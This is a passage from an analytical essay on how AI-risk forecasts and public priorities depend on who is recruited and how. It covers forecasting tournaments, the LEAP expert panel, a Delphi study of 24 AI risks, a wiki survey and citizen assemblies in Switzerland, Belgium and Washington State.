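Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical forecaster to about the 84th percentile. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak. They did not beat the trend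 rule.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the near-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-term views to trust. Every correlation was close to zero.

The experts in this tournament were as accurate as the superforecasters, so it doesn't support the main argument for preferring 0.38% to 3%, which was that better forecasters think AI is safe. Nor does it show that the most accurate forecasters were the most worried. The AI experts as a group expected more of AI and feared it more, but participants with better overall scores were no more worried than the rest.

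The result removes a reason for favouring either side, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging extinction. With at most 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with true values of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If half of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.14, too small to detect. The participants were also nearly all good forecasters, so they differed little in skill, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

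Someone who gives the groups equal weight still has to choose how to combine their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%, and the geometric mean is 1.1%.

The next questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree sharply on some of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will gain more credit from that question than from any of the benchmark questions. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain very little, because a 99% forecast that he wouldn't scores only slightly better than a 91% one.

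### An experiment with people picked to disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for the project. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median among the 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, was 0.12%.

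Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. This definition excluded a future in which AI took power from a large and prosperous population, which the 2026 summit survey would have counted because it also asked about permanent disempowerment.

The organisers recruited people for holding strongly opposed views, so the 20% and 0.12% estimates don't represent experts and superforecasters in general. The 167-fold gap between the groups is mainly a result of that recruitment. In the 2022 tournament, which didn't select participants for their estimates, the gap on extinction was eightfold. People at the ends of the range also tend to be the least likely to change their minds, so their steadfastness is weak evidence of whether a typical expert could be persuaded. The design is better suited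 to finding out why people disagree, which was its stated purpose.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their views about 2100. Such questions are hard to find. A worried expert might put the risk at 20% and think some warning sign is 60% likely to appear by 2030. The expert would go up to 26% if it appeared and down to 11% if it didn't, which averages out at 20%, as it must if the present estimate already reflects what might happen. A sceptic stays at about 0.1% either way and gives the sign only a 20% chance. Using the midpoint of 40% as the sign's probability, the expected gap between them falls from about 20 points to 17. If both had put the sign at 60%, the expected gap would not have shrunk.

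Two camps can be expected to converge as events unfold only where they predict different events. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. The collaboration had the same problem. One of the best cruxes its participants found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of 20, and neither side moved much towards the other during the project.

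The two groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low reported well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics, then, thought AI could do serious harm but doubted that the worst would come this century, or that it would take the form of near-extinction. The study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

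### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly to track changes of opinion that a single tournament would miss. The panel began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the backgrounds of the 277 experts who responded that August and September: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. These backgrounds are much more varied than those in the 2022 tournament. However, the public group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, reweighted to match the US population.

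The share of participants who kept responding again differed between groups. In the second wave, 58 of the 60 superforecasters (97%) responded, compared with 82% of the experts and about 73% of the public. Across the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

It is easy to mistake a prediction of other people's answers for a probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute did so in the first results from its LEAP panel. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out the difference. One expert might be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose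 the rapid scenario, while another thinks there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will. Both would answer 25%, but the first thinks it almost certain that most of the panel will reject the rapid description. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, as recorded in the updates to *Introducing LEAP*.

Critics also objected that respondents had only three scenarios and no way to reject them all. In the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one critic argued that even the slow scenario contained disputed developments, such as capable household robots, which Metaculus users didn't expect until 2032. A respondent who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow".

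Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of forecasts, from April and May 2026. Participants estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and expects it in 2047 if it happens.

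The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Taking the medians at face value, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and an expert with these views would give a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. That is about 25 years later than the dates that Metaculus users and the guests at the 2026 summit gave. Selection can't account for all of the difference, because the panel used a much stricter definition of AGI, which covers every occupation and caps the cost.

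The panel's expectations have also risen. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new recruits can't have caused the rise. People who left could have affected it only if their views would have changed differently from those of people who stayed. Most individuals' ratings changed by less than one level, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

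Superforecasters' views shifted more over nine months of news than the tournament participants' views had over four months of debate, and on some AI questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. The best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

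In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same order as in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the answer, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

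Forecasts of harm depend on recruitment in a different way. The 2022 tournament and the panel's ninth wave used the same definition of an AI catastrophe and the same deadline of 2100. The AI experts in 2022 gave 12%, while the panel's median expert gave 10% even assuming rapid AI progress. If the panel's experts consider rapid progress the most dangerous case, their overall estimates can't be higher than their estimates for that case, so their overall median is at most 10%. The later experts were less alarmed although AI had advanced faster than almost anyone predicted. Some may have become more confident in safety measures, but the more likely reason is that the panel drew on economists and industry staff, while the tournament drew on people already interested in existential risk.

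The panel's superforecasters consider some serious AI harms likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. All three groups' forecasts can eventually be scored.

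## Foresight exercises and citizen panels

Delphi studies, citizen panels and wiki surveys collect judgements about AI that nobody will ever score against actual outcomes. Wiki surveys are online polls in which participants vote on statements and can add new ones for others to vote on. Organisers of these exercises have more control over who takes part than forum operators do, but the people they invite can decline, so some self-selection remains.

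### How experts joined the Delphi study

The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and posted a self-nomination form online. It tracked responses only to the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, the other 109 (40% of the panel) came through the networks or the form. The number of people who saw those invitations and did not respond is unknown.

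Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team defined an expert as someone who knows about identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. These criteria exclude people who know little about the subject, but probably also some who think the harms are minor and so work on something else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more worried than the rest of the field. Only nine of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked at a leading AI company.

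Experts also chose which risks to rate, since the survey asked them about severity only in areas where they claimed expertise. As a result, 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. Specialists might exaggerate the danger they work on, but they don't always seem to. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the whole panel picked its top concerns, but only twentieth in severity when rated by people who claimed expertise in it.

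### What the experts saw of one another's views

In the second round, participants saw histograms of the first-round answers and other experts' anonymous written reasons, and could revise their own ratings. The third round repeated this with the second-round results. People can still move towards the most common answer when responses are anonymous, much as the students in Zurich moved towards the estimates they saw.

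A language model wrote part of the feedback. One third-round example, on AI that pursues its own goals, shows an AI-generated summary above 12 expert comments. The summary starts with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and ends with those who found the danger implausible. Because 125 panellists had claimed expertise on this risk, those who read only the summary saw an AI-generated account of the views of just 12 of them.

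The best test for herding would be to compare the first-round answers, which people gave independently, with the third-round ones. The team has published its data, so other researchers may be able to do this. Small changes between rounds would be hard to interpret, though, because the survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically. People could have considered the others' reasons and rejected them, or just clicked through.

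Dropouts can also shift the results, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but fewer people left this time. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. If the 58 who left had put a risk at 5% and the others had put it at 15%, their leaving would have raised the average from 12.9% to 15%.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but some of this pattern comes from how they measured consensus. The experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a clear majority chose the median itself. Of the ratings with a median of 5, 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. A median of 5 requires about half the experts to choose 5, whereas the median can be 3 when only 20% choose 3 and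 the rest split evenly between 2 and 4.

Other Delphi studies have used far fewer people. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round study of 29 European experts in mid-2024. The researchers chose them for their expertise in digital and AI policy; some had published on the subject and others worked in the relevant department of the European Commission. The first round of this "policy Delphi" was meant to expose the issues on which experts disagreed most. The number of academics fell from eight to six between rounds.

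*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relied on a convenience sample (people who were easy for the researchers to recruit) of nine cybersecurity experts. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert therefore had to give 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. The process takes weeks or months. These estimates are much more specific than a single percentage for "catastrophe", but few people have the time and interest to provide them. If the nine experts' errors correlate at 0.2, they provide about as much information as three and a half independent judges.

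### What "more than 10%" means

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above that level without new measures, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a catastrophe.

The study's threshold of a million deaths is low compared with those in forecasts of existential risk. It is about one person in 8,000, while the 2022 tournament's definition of catastrophe required one in ten, or 800 times as many. The study's top level of severity also includes everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so almost nothing can be inferred from the percentages about how likely experts thought extinction was. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts from tournaments with the stricter definition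 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

Financial losses can also make an outcome catastrophic without any deaths. The threshold of $100 billion is about 0.1% of annual world output, but the scale describes losses at this level as "economic collapse". An expert who relied on the description would have imagined a far rarer event than one who relied on the number. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, far below the values that governments of rich countries use to weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules.

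The team raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The level below, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither level. The team also didn't specify in the published scale whether to add up losses over the five years. One panellist doubted that realistic measures could keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. That loss is catastrophic if added up over five years, to $100 billion, but falls into the gap between the levels if each year is counted separately.

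The percentages are means, which a few high answers can raise well above the median. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and means and medians tend to differ most when there is such disagreement. Fewer than 18 risks would probably have passed 10% if the team had used medians. Some of the means are also close to 10%. The mean for false or misleading information is 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

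Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks would either all happen or all not happen, it would be 10%. The experts didn't estimate this, and the study warns against reading the results as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will occur.

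It is also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. Slattery (2026), one of the study's lead researchers, announced the results on the EA Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would hardly change, the experts might be reporting how dangerous the world is rather than how much danger AI adds. One panellist had raised a similar problem in a written comment, asking whether harm meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. A future study could settle this by asking a random half of its experts about, for instance, cyberattacks from all sources and the other half about cyberattacks that use AI.

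These problems affect the percentages more than the comparison between risks, because experts rated all 24 on the same scale. But the order of the top five is also uncertain, because their mean severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale and different experts rated each one.

### Voting on statements

A wiki survey lets participants help set the questions. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, ran one with 1,000 Americans whose age, gender, income and region matched the national census. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them. According to the nonprofit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public by repeatedly choosing between two possible endings. The software ranked the endings by how often they won. Unlike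 forum readers, participants didn't choose from a list with the most popular items at the top.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, but all five of the highest-scoring statements came from participants. If authorship had made no difference to scores, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 330. This is a good reason to let participants add statements, since the organisers' own list would have missed the most popular ones. The wording may also have contributed to the result. The organisers wrote their statements to match particular tests of AI models, while participants could express broad aims. One of the top five said that AI should help people and not hurt them, which few voters would reject in favour of something more technical.

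The organisers also decided what people could vote on, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought nobody could act on, such as the statement that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Some participants may have agreed with that more than with any statement on the list, but the ranking can't show how many. The wording of the question also assumed that AI could be made safe for the public.

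Wording seems to have mattered for the statements that remained. A call for sufficient regulation came second, with a score of 66, but a statement that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored 35, the third-lowest. Voters may have wanted moderate rules, or the comparison may have put them off. A ranking doesn't show which explanation is right or how strongly anyone felt.

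Matching the sample to the census reduces only some of the possible selection bias, because people of the same age and income can hold different views on AI, and those more interested in it may be more likely to accept an invitation. Invitees were told that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Self-selection was stronger at the next stage, a discussion with OpenAI. The organisers contacted the first few participants who volunteered, checked that they were seriously interested, and chose six. The report quotes several of them on the danger of relying too heavily on AI. Their remarks help explain why people worry, but six early volunteers can't show how widespread the worry is.

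California has since held a consultation without sampling. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes Engaged California, an online programme that the state opened to every resident in May 2026. The themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Participants select themselves, as they do on a forum, although the programme reaches a different public. The results show what motivated residents want. To learn whether other residents agree, the state would need to ask a random sample the same questions.

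### Panels chosen by lottery

Organisers who use a lottery can invite people who have never shown any interest in AI. In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss federal technology university in Lausanne, held a four-day assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with researchers from the University of Geneva. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records how many people took part at each stage, so readers can see where self-selection occurred.

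The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent them all a questionnaire about AI, and 734 people (10%) replied. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers chose 40 of them for the panel, about one in 175 of the people originally contacted.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Panel (40) |
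|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a 10-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be right-leaning. About 15% of right-leaning respondents volunteered, compared with 25% of everyone else who gave a political position. Volunteers were also more likely to live in Vaud, the canton where the assembly met, perhaps because the trip was shorter.

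To correct for this, the organisers gave each volunteer a probability of selection that depended on their age, sex, education and politics, and drew names at random. If someone refused, they drew a replacement in the same way. The draw more than reversed the education gap. It had less effect on politics, and the left's share rose slightly. But only 37 members gave a political position, three of them on the right. One more member on the right would have brought that share to about 11%, the same as in the survey.

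A weighted draw can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure and choose to balance. They had asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI but didn't use the answers to balance the panel. The draw also couldn't include the 6,266 people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI. If being very worried about AI had a correlation of only 0.05 with replying, Meng's formula implies that a survey figure of 63% would be about 7 points too high. The panel members also voted regularly, which suggests that people willing to give up two weekends for a public discussion were overrepresented.

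Belgium ran a larger panel during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people and that more than 1,000 expressed interest. From these they drew 60, using quotas to make the group representative, except that they deliberately gave a third of the places to people aged 16 to 24. This was far more than that group's share of the population, but the organisers expected AI to affect young people most. About 6% of those invited in Belgium came forward, compared with 2.5% in Switzerland, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the Swiss volunteers had also filled in a questionnaire and confirmed that they were free on all four days.

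Local governments have also begun to use the method. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington. The residents met over three weekends to discuss how the county should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Because the question was so specific, the assembly could give the county practical advice, but it had little reason to consider whether AI threatens humanity.

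### Who chooses the speakers

Even if a lottery picks a panel's members fairly, the organisers decide which experts the panel hears. At the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center that organised it, gave the introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The other speakers included two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. One of the panel's 20 proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL listed as the first example. The proposal may be sensible, but a panel that met elsewhere might have chosen different examples.

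Panel members also became more favourable towards AI over the four days, by a statistically significant amount, while the audience at the Harvard talk on AI risk moved in the opposite direction. Each audience may have learned something true or may have been influenced by the speakers. Neither event included a comparison group that heard different speakers, so the results can't separate these explanations.

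The participants thought the process was fair. In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 completed, they gave EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality and the facilitators 9.7 for taking opposing arguments into account. This is good evidence that participants didn't feel pressured, but people who are new to a subject can't easily tell which arguments the speakers left out.

The members also had considerable control over the agenda. In Switzerland, they proposed issues in small groups, voted on them, and narrowed eight sets of issues to five. In Belgium, the organisers left the scope open, and the participants chose six areas, including defence, health, and democracy and the media. This is a stronger reply, although people can only propose issues they have heard of.

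Another answer is to change who organises the panels. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make such deliberation part of international AI governance. Independence would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the organiser would still have to choose speakers.

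Opposing sides could each choose half of the speakers, as opponents in an adversarial collaboration each state their own case. Organisers could also measure the speakers' influence by having two panels hear different experts. The Swiss team had 177 volunteers, enough for two panels of 40 drawn in the same way. If the two panels had still made similar recommendations, the choice of experts would have been much less of a concern.

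Some critics also object that citizen panels take power from elected representatives. Wetherall-Grujić replies that most panels, including Belgium's, only advise legislators. That answers the objection, but advice that leans towards the organisers' views can still mislead legislators.

### Priorities and probabilities

Panels and wiki surveys also don't produce a number to compare with a forum's p(doom). The Swiss assembly's proposals, for example, can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. They included a new federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

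The panels' organisers were asking how much risk a society should accept and which harms it should prevent first. The answers depend partly on what people value, so people who forecast badly, as the public sample did in the 2022 tournament, can still have a legitimate say. A panel's priorities are therefore useful to governments, but they are weak evidence of whether a forum's estimate is too high. They are better evidence of whether forum members worry about the same things as other people.

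| Group | What it was asked | What came first | Where loss of control over AI came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at the 2026 summit on existential risk | What needs more effort | AI-enabled human takeover was a priority for 43 of 59 | Guests leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI |
| Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures | Dangerous capabilities, 21.5% | Misaligned AI, about 17% |
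| Collective Intelligence Project | Which of two statements about AI safety matters more | Human oversight; misuse was the highest-ranked danger | "Advanced AI" came sixth of 15 categories |
| EPFL AI Center, survey respondents | Which problems concern you | Malicious uses, 81% very or extremely concerned | AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 63%, fourth of six |

Deliberate misuse of AI ranks near the top of every list. The Delphi panel's most common personal concern was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of experts put among their top three. Choosing three of the 24 risks at random would have given each an average of 12.5%, so the panel had no overwhelming favourite. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%. This resembles the summit guests' concern about small groups seizing power, although the two groups were recruited very differently.

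The forums differ most from the public in how much attention they give to AI that escapes human control. Still, nearly two-thirds of the Swiss respondents were very or extremely concerned about this danger, and about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. Loss of control ranked lower because even more people were concerned about hacking, deepfakes and privacy, which are already in the news.

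A low ranking also doesn't show that people think the danger is unlikely, since the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 15% in the Rethink Priorities poll. People may not see what a government could do about it.

The concern about uncontrollable AI almost disappeared between the Swiss survey and the assembly's proposals. The preamble calls for limits on how far AI systems can decide on their own, and describes AI as a good servant and a bad master. But none of the 20 proposals deals specifically with AI that its developers can't control. The members may have decided that other problems were more urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about this one. The speakers may also have spent little time on it. Organisers could learn more by asking a future panel directly what should be done about such systems, after it has heard from experts who disagree about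 how likely they are.
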